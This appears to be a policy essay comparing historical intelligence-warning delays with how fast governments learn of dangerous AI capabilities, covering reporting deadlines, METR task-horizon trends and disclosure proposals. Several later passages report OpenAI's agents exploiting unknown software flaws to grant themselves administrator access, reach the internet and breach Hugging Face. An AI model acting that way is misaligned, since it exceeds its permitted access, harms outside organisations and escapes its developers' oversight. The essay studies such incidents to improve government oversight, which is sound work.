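Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, saw the British report that autumn and recognised it as the work of very good physicists. In the terms used for Halden, T2 came in October 1941 and T3 about a year later. A competent physicist could presumably have judged the report in a week. But according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the scientists whom officials consulted in 1942 didn't learn what the spies had found. Even Kurchatov couldn't share it with his colleagues. Secrecy protected the source, but it also kept the report from most of the people who could understand it.

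Historians disagree about who finally prompted Stalin to act. The same review doubts that Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, criticises Holloway for giving too much weight to Stalin's decisions and credits Beria with alerting him in early 1942. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, describe a report from Beria only that autumn, and present the affair as a model of cooperation between scientists and spies. If Stalin knew in early 1942, more than half of the delay came after the news reached him.

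Soviet spies had reported on the American bomb project, but the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. Kurchatov's laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, and Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the bombing. The spying still saved the Soviet Union time, about a year according to the Kurchatov Institute's historians and a year or two according to Burr. The CIA's analysts thought it hadn't helped the Soviet Union at all, and according to Steury they still thought so in July 1950.

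### Sputnik

The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, shortly after the United States had announced the same. American intelligence took the announcement seriously. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) documents the warnings from CIA files. In a formal estimate of December 1955, intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they judged that it could do so before the end of that year. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957.

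President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik didn't raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few people believed him. Newspapers wrote that the Soviet Union had taken the government by surprise, and many Americans feared that a country able to launch a satellite could soon launch a nuclear missile at them.

Eisenhower's advisers had also expected this reaction. Richard Bissell of the CIA argued in 1954 that the United States should launch the first satellite for prestige, and in 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a White House aide, called it a race the country must not lose. But Eisenhower cared more about the science and about keeping satellites separate from military missiles. He chose a rocket that wouldn't be ready before 1958 over an Army proposal to launch a year earlier.

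Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure over Sputnik. The dated estimates support them, though they were writing in the CIA's own journal and might be expected to defend the agency. They concede that the agency could give only strategic warning, meaning knowledge that something is coming, and not tactical warning, which includes the date. In an internal CIA history from 1972, Karl Weber blames the White House for treating time as "a secondary factor". James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the public was alarmed partly because it didn't know how much the United States had under way. If so, a speech by the president about that work in the summer of 1957 might have helped a good deal, whereas more intelligence would have helped very little.

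### India's tests in 1998

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised American intelligence. Two years earlier, State Department analysts had predicted that India could prepare a test without the United States noticing, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations at Pokhran, the Indian test site. The pictures were "as clear as mud", in a phrase from the declassified files that Burr (2013) published, but Washington protested and India held off. Clark (2021) writes that India used what it learned from the protest to plan an elaborate deception. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, says only that the protest may have shown India what the satellites could see.

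A new Indian government took office in March 1998. Its leading party had campaigned on a promise to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". When American diplomats raised the subject in April, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing their whole security policy and would do nothing hasty. India began testing nuclear weapons on 11 May. It had hidden the preparations from satellites and told only a small circle of ministers and officials.

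George Tenet, the CIA's director, admitted that his agencies had got India's nuclear tests wrong, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee called it a colossal failure. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of nuclear espionage, told the Indian newspaper DNA that it was partly an American failure and partly a success for Indian secrecy (*CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests and how*). Secrecy explains why the satellites saw so little, but not why analysts gave so little weight to a published promise. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) suggests that India's retreat in 1995 had helped persuade them that it would back down again.

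A retired admiral, David Jeremiah, reviewed the failure for Tenet within ten days. He found that the agencies collected far more images than anyone had time to look at, and he recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge the analysts' assumptions. The recommendation is sensible, but it might not have helped in 1998. A respected scholar quoted by Best wrote that spring that the new government was unlikely to risk antagonising the United States by "going openly nuclear".

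### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The longest of the five delays was in discovering the Soviet biological weapons programme, which produced no test for anyone to detect. The Soviet Union was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, when the treaty came into force in 1975. By then Moscow had set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed weapons while appearing to be a civilian drugs and vaccines business.

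In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind, leaving physical evidence of Soviet biological weapons work. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but several respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when investigators were able to visit the city and map where the victims had been.

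Satellites did little to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik changed Western opinion when he defected to Britain in October 1989. He had directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, the program's nominally civilian arm, and he described a network of laboratories employing many thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and provided further information.

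The agencies had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for years and said so, but they had badly underestimated its size and lacked conclusive evidence until Pasechnik defected. Whether they failed to warn their governments adequately is therefore debatable. Relying on a single witness, even a well-placed one, is also risky, because he knows his own institute best and his new hosts may reward him for alarming news. The British and American governments could trust Pasechnik more once Alibek, from a different part of the organisation, had given much the same account.

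### Whom the news surprised

US analysts had forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb for mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. They correctly anticipated the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, yet it shocked the public more. One reason may be who broke the news. Truman announced the Soviet bomb himself, partly to get ahead of any boasting from Moscow, according to History News Network. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949), he told Americans that the government had always taken this possibility into account. This overstated the government's foresight, but he could say it before anyone else had framed the story. Eisenhower had much better forecasts, but he had to explain himself five days after the satellite began transmitting from orbit.

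In Moscow in 1941, intelligence officers had a correct report that their chief distrusted. India's nuclear tests in 1998 surprised nearly everybody in Washington. A government that wants to avoid the next surprise therefore has to ask who was surprised last time. Better sensors or more spies would have helped with India and the biological weapons, but not with Sputnik or with DeepSeek-R1, which surprised investors even though specialists had largely expected it.

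### What an AI developer gives away

Chemists learned from the dust of the 1949 Soviet test that a bomb had exploded, roughly when, and what it was made of. Data centres release no comparable evidence. A training run uses a lot of power and many chips, which leave traces, but those traces look the same whether or not the finished model can break into a power company. Like the uranium estimates, they measure only a project's inputs. The CIA wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union needed the same quality of ore as the United States. Officials could make a similar mistake by assuming that a rival needs as much compute as the last American model did.

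AI accidents can leave evidence outside a laboratory, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did, but governments can't rely on accidents for warning. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

Flyorov's method of inferring secret work from a lack of publications works only in a field where researchers normally publish. Frontier AI developers already keep many of their methods secret, so another gap in publication is weak evidence. A narrower gap might still be worth asking about, for instance if a company stopped publishing on one subject but kept hiring for it.

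Other differences make AI easier to follow. States ran all five of the older programmes and could punish people who talked. The leading AI developers are private companies that publish test scores partly to attract customers, investors and staff. Their engineers also change jobs. Pasechnik had to leave his country to tell anyone what he knew, while a researcher who moves between San Francisco companies can legally take much of their general knowledge along, even if a confidentiality agreement covers the details. Most of that knowledge goes to competitors, though, and a government benefits only if some of these researchers join it or are willing to talk to it.

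## Reporting delays compared with the speed of AI progress

Moscow took almost a year to act on the British report on the atomic bomb, and then seven more years to build one. A government that took a year to act on news of an AI model would be several generations of models behind. The effect of a shorter delay depends on how far the models advance during it.

### Every channel on one clock

The last column of this table shows the estimated information lag (T0 to T3), assuming that the developer notices the capability after 20 days and that news takes three weeks to get from the office that receives it to senior officials, as in the Halden example.

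| Channel | Trigger | Earliest point in a model's life | Deadline | Likely delay, T0 to T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute notice | Planned run above 10^25 operations | Before training | 2 weeks | Arrives before T0, but doesn't describe abilities |
| State summary of internal risk | Developer's own assessment | Internal use | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule | 6 to 19 weeks, if the state passes it on |
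| State incident report | Usually death or injury | Internal use | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 | No limit |
| EU serious-incident report | Serious harm or theft of weights | Internal use, though lawyers dispute this | 2 to 15 days | No limit |
| US or British testing | Developer's invitation | Training in theory, the last weeks before release in practice | None | Roughly the internal period |
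| EU Model Report | Sale in the EU | Release | Day of release, or 15 business days later | Internal period plus 3 weeks |
| Private briefing | Developer's decision | T1 | None | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Leak or whistleblower | An employee's decision, or an accident | T1 | None | Days to never |
| Spying on a foreign developer | Successful collection | T1 | None | Weeks to never |
| Tests of a foreign model | Public release | Release | None | Internal period plus 6 weeks |

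Incident reports have the shortest deadlines but start late, while briefings and leaks can start early but have no deadline. The states' summaries of internal risk come closest to combining an early start with a fixed schedule.

### How fast the models improve

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled newcomer to the project five hours, though the model itself usually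 works several times faster.

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t days:

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
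|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 2% |
| 15 days | 8% | 12% |
| 60 days | 37% | 60% |
| 90 days | 61% | 102% |
| 180 days | 159% | 306% |

On these figures, the 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines that lawmakers argue over amount to at most a tenth of the horizon. Three months of internal use before any deadline begins to run takes up far more of it.

Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. But each doubling does not necessarily represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes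 are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. Part of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through this easier range.

Growth continued after that period, but its exact rate is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the best time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. That implies a doubling in roughly two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement may have been very small or very large. METR's January task set had only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on just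 five of them. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's evaluations add further delay. Each takes at least a week or two, and METR publishes results only for public models, so an official who waited for its chart would always have slightly outdated information about the frontier. METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 8 May, 31 days after Anthropic announced the model, or about a third of the doubling time at the fastest rate.

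Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart exaggerates what models can do at work. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR concedes much of this, since its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and most jobs don't. The objection probably carries less weight for hacking, because a break-in also has a clear goal and the attacker can see whether it worked.

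OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)). The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise may only reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Success rates also varied widely by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)).

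AI progress may be speeding up. In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

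Anthropic had said something similar that week in its filing for a share sale, which stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. If so, as much progress now happens during a 45-day delay as used to happen in 90 days. Buck makes the same point about company insiders in Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, arguing that a two-month head start is worth more when progress is faster.

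AI progress can outpace reporting deadlines. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. On 16 October an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published the refutation later that month. A report due within 15 days of the discovery could have arrived as late as 31 October, when anyone could already read the proof. Neither result was dangerous in itself, and credit in mathematics goes to whoever publishes first, so the companies had good reason to publish quickly. A company that found a new way to break into computers would have less reason to disclose it quickly.

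### How far internal models are ahead

The gap between internal and public models can mean either how long a model exists before customers get it or how much better the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. Buck estimates that insiders learn things two and a half months before outsiders do.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post, tried to measure the difference in ability from METR's Anthropic data. Two unnamed internal models in METR's graph carry the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Since the index was rising by about 29 points a year, that equals three weeks of progress. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. If that is right, the comparison shows that customers get a slightly weaker version, but not how long the stronger one had existed before they got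 anything.

Anthropic's later figures point to a longer gap. By September, an internal model had already outscored Claude Fable 5.2, which customers got in November, so the public was at least two months behind. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* relays a longer estimate from August by Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He said that an Anthropic model that finished training in February still hadn't been formally released six months later, and that the gap between internal and public models was growing. The article calls the model "Metis", which may be a mishearing of Mythos. If so, selected partners had been using it since April, and the six-month delay applies only to general release.

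Even a short period of exclusive access to a new model can be valuable to its developer. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was celebrating a launch, so the six-month figure deserves some scepticism, but companies still have an incentive to keep the next model internal for longer.

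Fears about safety could have the same effect. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies doubt whether their newest models are safe to release at all. If a company never releases a model, the gap lasts indefinitely.

### A dangerous skill on day 0

Suppose a Californian developer plans a large training run, and 60 days later, on day 0, its model gains a dangerous hacking skill. Employees use the model from that day on. The company notices the skill on day 20 and releases the model to the public on day 90.

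Some further assumptions are necessary. The company briefs a federal office 18 days after noticing, as Halden did, and its next summary for California falls due on day 50. Federal testers get the model 30 days before release and need two weeks. A foreign government starts testing on release day and takes 22 days, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Every finding then needs three weeks to reach senior officials. The table shows the day on which they understand it, for three release dates:

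| Channel | Release on day 20 | Release on day 90 | Release on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute notice (arrives by day −46) | Never, by itself | Never, by itself | Never, by itself |
| Private briefing | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| California summary, if the state passes it on | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Federal testing | Probably never | 95 | 185 |
| EU Model Report | 41 | 111 | 201 |
| Foreign government's tests | 63 | 133 | 223 |
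| Incident reports | Never, without harm or theft | Never, without harm or theft | Never, without harm or theft |

Only the briefing and the summary inform senior officials before release on day 90. The company may skip the briefing, and whether the summary arrives in time depends on when it happens to fall due. If it had been due on day 19, the next one would have come on about day 110, and officials would have understood the skill on day 131. The federal testers have their result by day 74, 16 days before release, but the people who could act on it learn of it five days too late. A testing centre that sent its results directly to the White House could fix that without a change in the law.

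If the company releases on day 20, senior officials don't learn of the skill in time through any channel. The federal testers' 30 days begin on day −10, before the model has the skill, and the testers finish on day 4. They could find the skill if the company sent them the newest version and they started again, but a company in a hurry might not suggest this. The EU's Model Report arrives sooner than in the other cases and may well arrive before the briefing, but it will describe the skill only if the company notices it in time. By day 41, customers have had the model for three weeks.

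If the model is released on day 180, every channel that depends on release lags by more than six months. If the task horizon of the best models doubles every 89 days, it would be four times as long by release day as on day 0. European officials would have learned from the compute notice, well in advance, that a large run was coming, and they might have learned the rest from a phone call on day 30.

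Officials can learn of a capability jump later and still get as much warning before attacks begin. Suppose the company's safeguards hold, and attackers get the capability only when somebody publishes a comparable open model six months after release. Attacks would begin around day 200, 270 or 360, depending on how long the company uses the model internally before releasing it. The average lag of open models on general ability has been four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's count, but six to seven in hacking. Officials who rely on the Model Report get 159 days of warning in every case, because a late release postpones the attacks as much as the report. Officials whom the company briefed get more warning when the internal period is longer, with 141, 211 or 301 days.

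That argument is weakest in assuming that the skill stays inside the company. Rivals may be close behind, as OpenAI was in April. If one of them released a comparable model on day 120, open copies might follow around day 300 whatever the first company did, and the Model Report of day 201 would come 99 days before them. A theft would leave even less time. If an intruder copied the weights and attacked on day 60, the private briefing would come one day before the attack, and every other channel would be too late. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a theft would also apply, provided that the company noticed the theft and accepted that the rule covered it.

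Warning time also has to cover repairs, and attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws before repairs reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the developers published the fixes but before users received them. If a government responds to a warning by having flaws fixed in public, attackers might use the published fixes to carry out the attack it was trying to prevent.

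A company could also use those 180 days to build a stronger successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help to develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the public to have the model for at least 90 days before it may help to build a successor. Patel's rule would push companies towards the first column of the table. Outsiders, including criminals, would learn sooner what the model can do, and government testers might have almost no time with it before release. The rule would address worries about runaway AI research better than worries about hacking.

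If the company in the example never releases its model, governments won't learn about it through federal testing, the Model Report or foreign tests. Their only remaining sources would be a voluntary briefing, a summary that California may not share, and anything an employee decides to disclose.

### Faster reports or better ones

The obvious remedy is to shorten the deadlines, but the usual objection is that companies would then send worse reports. This objection has some merit. A report filed within 72 hours of OpenAI's June security alert would probably have described a tolerable problem, and a useful account was not ready until August. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's concern that companies rush assessments when they are tied to a release date, and suggest that many incidents could have longer deadlines.

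OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. More checking before release would have caught some of these problems. But readers lost only about a day on the three bad papers and got the rest early, which is a reasonable trade-off if they expect corrections.

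Officials can do more damage than readers by trusting the first account of an event. They may have trusted a first account in June, when they forced Anthropic's best models offline about a day after Amazon's warning.

The standard reply to the objection is to split the report in two. Where fast reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first, with a thorough report once the company has resolved the problem or when officials ask. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way for incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then investigate the cause with extensive access to the model. Ortega borrows this arrangement from nuclear power and aviation. It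 answers the objection well because the investigation no longer has to fit within the company's reporting deadline.

Ortega's scheme covers only publicly deployed models, so in the example it would have no effect before day 90. If a government extended it to internal models and to test results, the notice would arrive on day 21 instead of day 38. Senior officials might then understand the skill on day 42 instead of day 59, and the horizon of the best models would grow by about 14% less before they did. This modest gain assumes that the three weeks officials take to understand the skill can start from a notice of a few sentences. If they can't make sense of the notice until the full report comes, T3 doesn't change. To benefit from the earlier notice, they need testers who can access the model on day 22.

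Faster reporting will also produce more false alarms. The United States had 111 before it detected the first Soviet atomic test, and it checked the real alert in the laboratory before the president announced the test.

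## Proposals for reporting capabilities directly

The Californian company in the last example learns of its model's hacking skill on day 20. Apart from a periodic summary for the state, no law requires it to tell an official until the model goes on sale in Europe or something goes wrong. Several proposals would have companies report such a capability when they discover it.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 66 experts to design a way for people who discover a dangerous capability to report it to those who can defend against it. They adapted it from the way security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and publishes only after the maker has had time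 to fix it.

### From finder to defenders

The finder of a capability, who may be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues would prefer to put this office inside the US government. The report gives the full results of the dangerous-capability tests, the training compute and the planned safeguards. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a rival model. O'Brien and colleagues want a legal deadline but don't choose one. They point to the 72 hours that a 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.

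The coordinator then sorts the reports by urgency, ideally using shared labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", which American cyber officials already use for software flaws. The labels would need rough numerical definitions, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

Serious reports would go to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Each kind of risk would have a lead agency, tentatively CISA for hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons. The lead agency would bring in other agencies and companies, and the most serious threats would go to the president and the National Security Council.

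The scheme puts publication last and sets no date for it. Defenders have time only while attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it.

In O'Brien and colleagues' main example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer guards the model more closely. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in several industries and get them fixed. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

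Anthropic voluntarily followed much of this route with Mythos, and the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised this as a "public-spirited process". But a year's head start now looks optimistic, since open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99% of the thousands of serious flaws it had found still needed attention, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

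### When there is nothing to patch

The summer's events at OpenAI show the difference between reporting a flaw and reporting a capability. In late June, OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, to make themselves administrators of an internal service. OpenAI found the intrusion on 5 July and told JFrog about the flaw the next day, so disclosure worked as it should. On 8 July the agents started using a different unknown flaw in the same product to reach the internet. JFrog could fix each flaw once it knew about it, but the models could still look for others.

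When software has a flaw, usually a single maker can repair it for everybody. Defending against a hacking capability takes thousands of repairs by different organisations, some of which no longer maintain the software in question. Each of those repairs is permanent, but for other capabilities there may be nothing to repair.

O'Brien and colleagues show this with their other example, an AI tool that designs viruses. Academics testing it before release discover that, with extra training and software, it can produce plausible designs for new pathogens. The designs differ enough from known dangerous sequences to pass the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Government laboratories confirm the finding. The responses are to restrict who can use the tool, develop screening that looks at what a sequence does, and work on vaccines. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, and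 in the example others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. It seems doubtful that DNA companies around the world could adopt a new screening method that quickly.

The threat of publication also stops being useful. Researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which makes the maker hurry. If a researcher tried to hurry a health department by publishing a method for designing pathogens, the publication would help attackers.

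Automated AI research fits the analogy worst, because it has no obvious victims who could prepare. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for the risk of models acting autonomously, so they would assign it to a team inside the coordinator's office. That team could follow developments closely, but it couldn't order the most useful responses, which would be to slow the work or guard the model better, because the office only passes on reports.

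### Scheduled reports and wider definitions

People think to report only striking findings, and several experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues worried that a system built around sudden jumps would miss a long run of small improvements. Scheduled reports on unreleased models, which Arnold and Llerena favour, would catch those improvements. The pending FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A summary of risks can still omit the model's capabilities, so a better law would require developers to report the test results of their strongest internal model.

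Arnold and Llerena would also widen the definition of an incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if it harmed nobody. Unexpected evidence of advanced skill in hacking or biology could also count, which would turn an incident law into a capability-reporting law. Because they accept that nobody can write a perfect list in advance, they would give the agency that receives the reports limited power to change the list by regulation, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that officials have come to understand.

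They also want the agency to have investigative powers, because a first report seldom contains what officials need. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, its account was still short compared with Hugging Face's detailed one (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An agency with the power to demand records could have asked that week whether the agents had misbehaved before, instead of waiting for OpenAI's August report.

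Ortega proposes a different way to make a test result count as an incident. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically able person without security training to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Anything that weakens a claim is an incident, so the developer would have to report a test in which the model gave that help. But developers write the claims themselves. If a company concedes that its model is an expert hacker and relies on safeguards instead, a test showing hacking skill wouldn't weaken any of its claims, so it wouldn't count as an incident.

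IFP concentrates on automated AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, and IFP replied with 23 recommendations. It wants companies to publish, among other things:

- how much better their internal models are than their public ones
- how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
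- how often a person checks or corrects the AI's work on each kind of task
- how fast their models are improving, and why

An official who saw these figures every few months could notice research speeding up before any single model looked alarming. But IFP would make publication voluntary and reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. A company making a breakthrough would have good commercial reasons to stop publishing just as the figures became important.

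### Officials inside the company

All these reports depend on the company recognising what its model can do. The alternative is to station officials inside the company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes resident inspectors with privileged access to security-relevant information, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Barnett lists the same idea among his options for tracking capabilities, and IFP would place CAISI's staff inside frontier companies.

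Inspectors would be fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues budget $400,000 a year for each employee of their coordinating office. At that rate, two inspectors at each of ten companies would cost $8 million a year, which is a trivial amount for the federal government but most of CAISI's present budget. It is less clear that nuclear-style inspection would work well for AI. An inspector can learn what is normal for a reactor because it changes slowly, but a developer's best internal model may change every few weeks.

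Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with company staff and a hotline whose operators understand AI. In one of their scenarios, worried employees are willing to warn the government but don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would solve both problems for very little money.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of the frontier companies' technical leaders and top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more government testing or call an emergency response. Easterly thinks this needs no new law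 or agency. The main advantage is that the news would reach someone with authority in the same week.

Companies may be reluctant to describe an unreleased model in front of their rivals. Easterly responds, from experience at CISA, that fierce competitors cooperate on security when the government brings them together for a clear purpose. But that experience mostly involved outside threats, and a company's own breakthrough is more sensitive.

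Governments could also share the information they already receive from developers. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. No American law requires Model Reports, but under such an agreement American officials could see material from the ones developers send to the EU. The clause doesn't require the United States to share anything in return.

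### Mythos and Hugging Face under each design

The two best-documented cases of 2026 give a rough idea of how much earlier officials would have heard. The table assumes reporting deadlines of 72 hours, and that Anthropic recognised Mythos's hacking skill by 28 February. Anthropic was warning officials by 29 March at the latest, so the table measures the gain for Mythos from that date. For Hugging Face, it measures the gain from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its models' role.

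| Design | Mythos: officials hear | Gain | Hugging Face: officials hear | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report to a coordinator | 3 March | 26 days | 8 July | 13 days |
| Report at the end of each quarter | 31 March | None (2 days later) | 30 June | 21 days |
| Wider incident definition | 3 March | 26 days | 29 May at best, 8 July more probably | 53 or 13 days |
| Resident inspector | 24 to 28 February | 29 to 33 days | 26 May at best, 27 June more probably | 56 or 24 days |
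| Weekly council | By 7 March | 22 days | Mid-July | A few days at most |
| Voluntary figures on AI research | When the company chooses | Unclear | When the company chooses | Probably none |
| Sharing under Article 78(5) | No earlier | None | No earlier | None |

The gains for Mythos are upper limits. If Anthropic was already warning officials around 10 March, as Fortune's account implies, a 72-hour reporting duty would have informed them a week sooner. If Anthropic told them in the first days, the duty would have saved no time. Anthropic also gave the model to government testers early enough to use their results in its own risk assessment. If the news took three weeks to move up through the government, a report on 3 March would have reached senior officials around 24 March, a week before Vice President Vance's call with technology chiefs. The duty might also have changed who heard about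 the model, since CISA would have been among the first recipients, up to five weeks before the announcement. A reporting duty would matter more with a company less willing to talk to the government.

With scheduled reports, luck determines whether one falls in the 38 days between 28 February and the announcement of Mythos. If a company files every 90 days and the date is random, the chance is 38/90, or 42%. Monthly reports would have guaranteed at least one in that period.

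The large gains for Hugging Face all depend on somebody at OpenAI having understood an early sign. OpenAI's representatives at Easterly's council would have been either the leaders who missed the significance of the agents' messages or colleagues who knew even less. The council might have helped after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, by having every company check whether its own agents were responsible.

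An inspector would have had the best chance in June. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue after the 27 June alert were presumably weighing what they would lose by stopping it, whereas an inspector would have had no stake in finishing the test. She would still have had to notice the alert among many others and see why it mattered.

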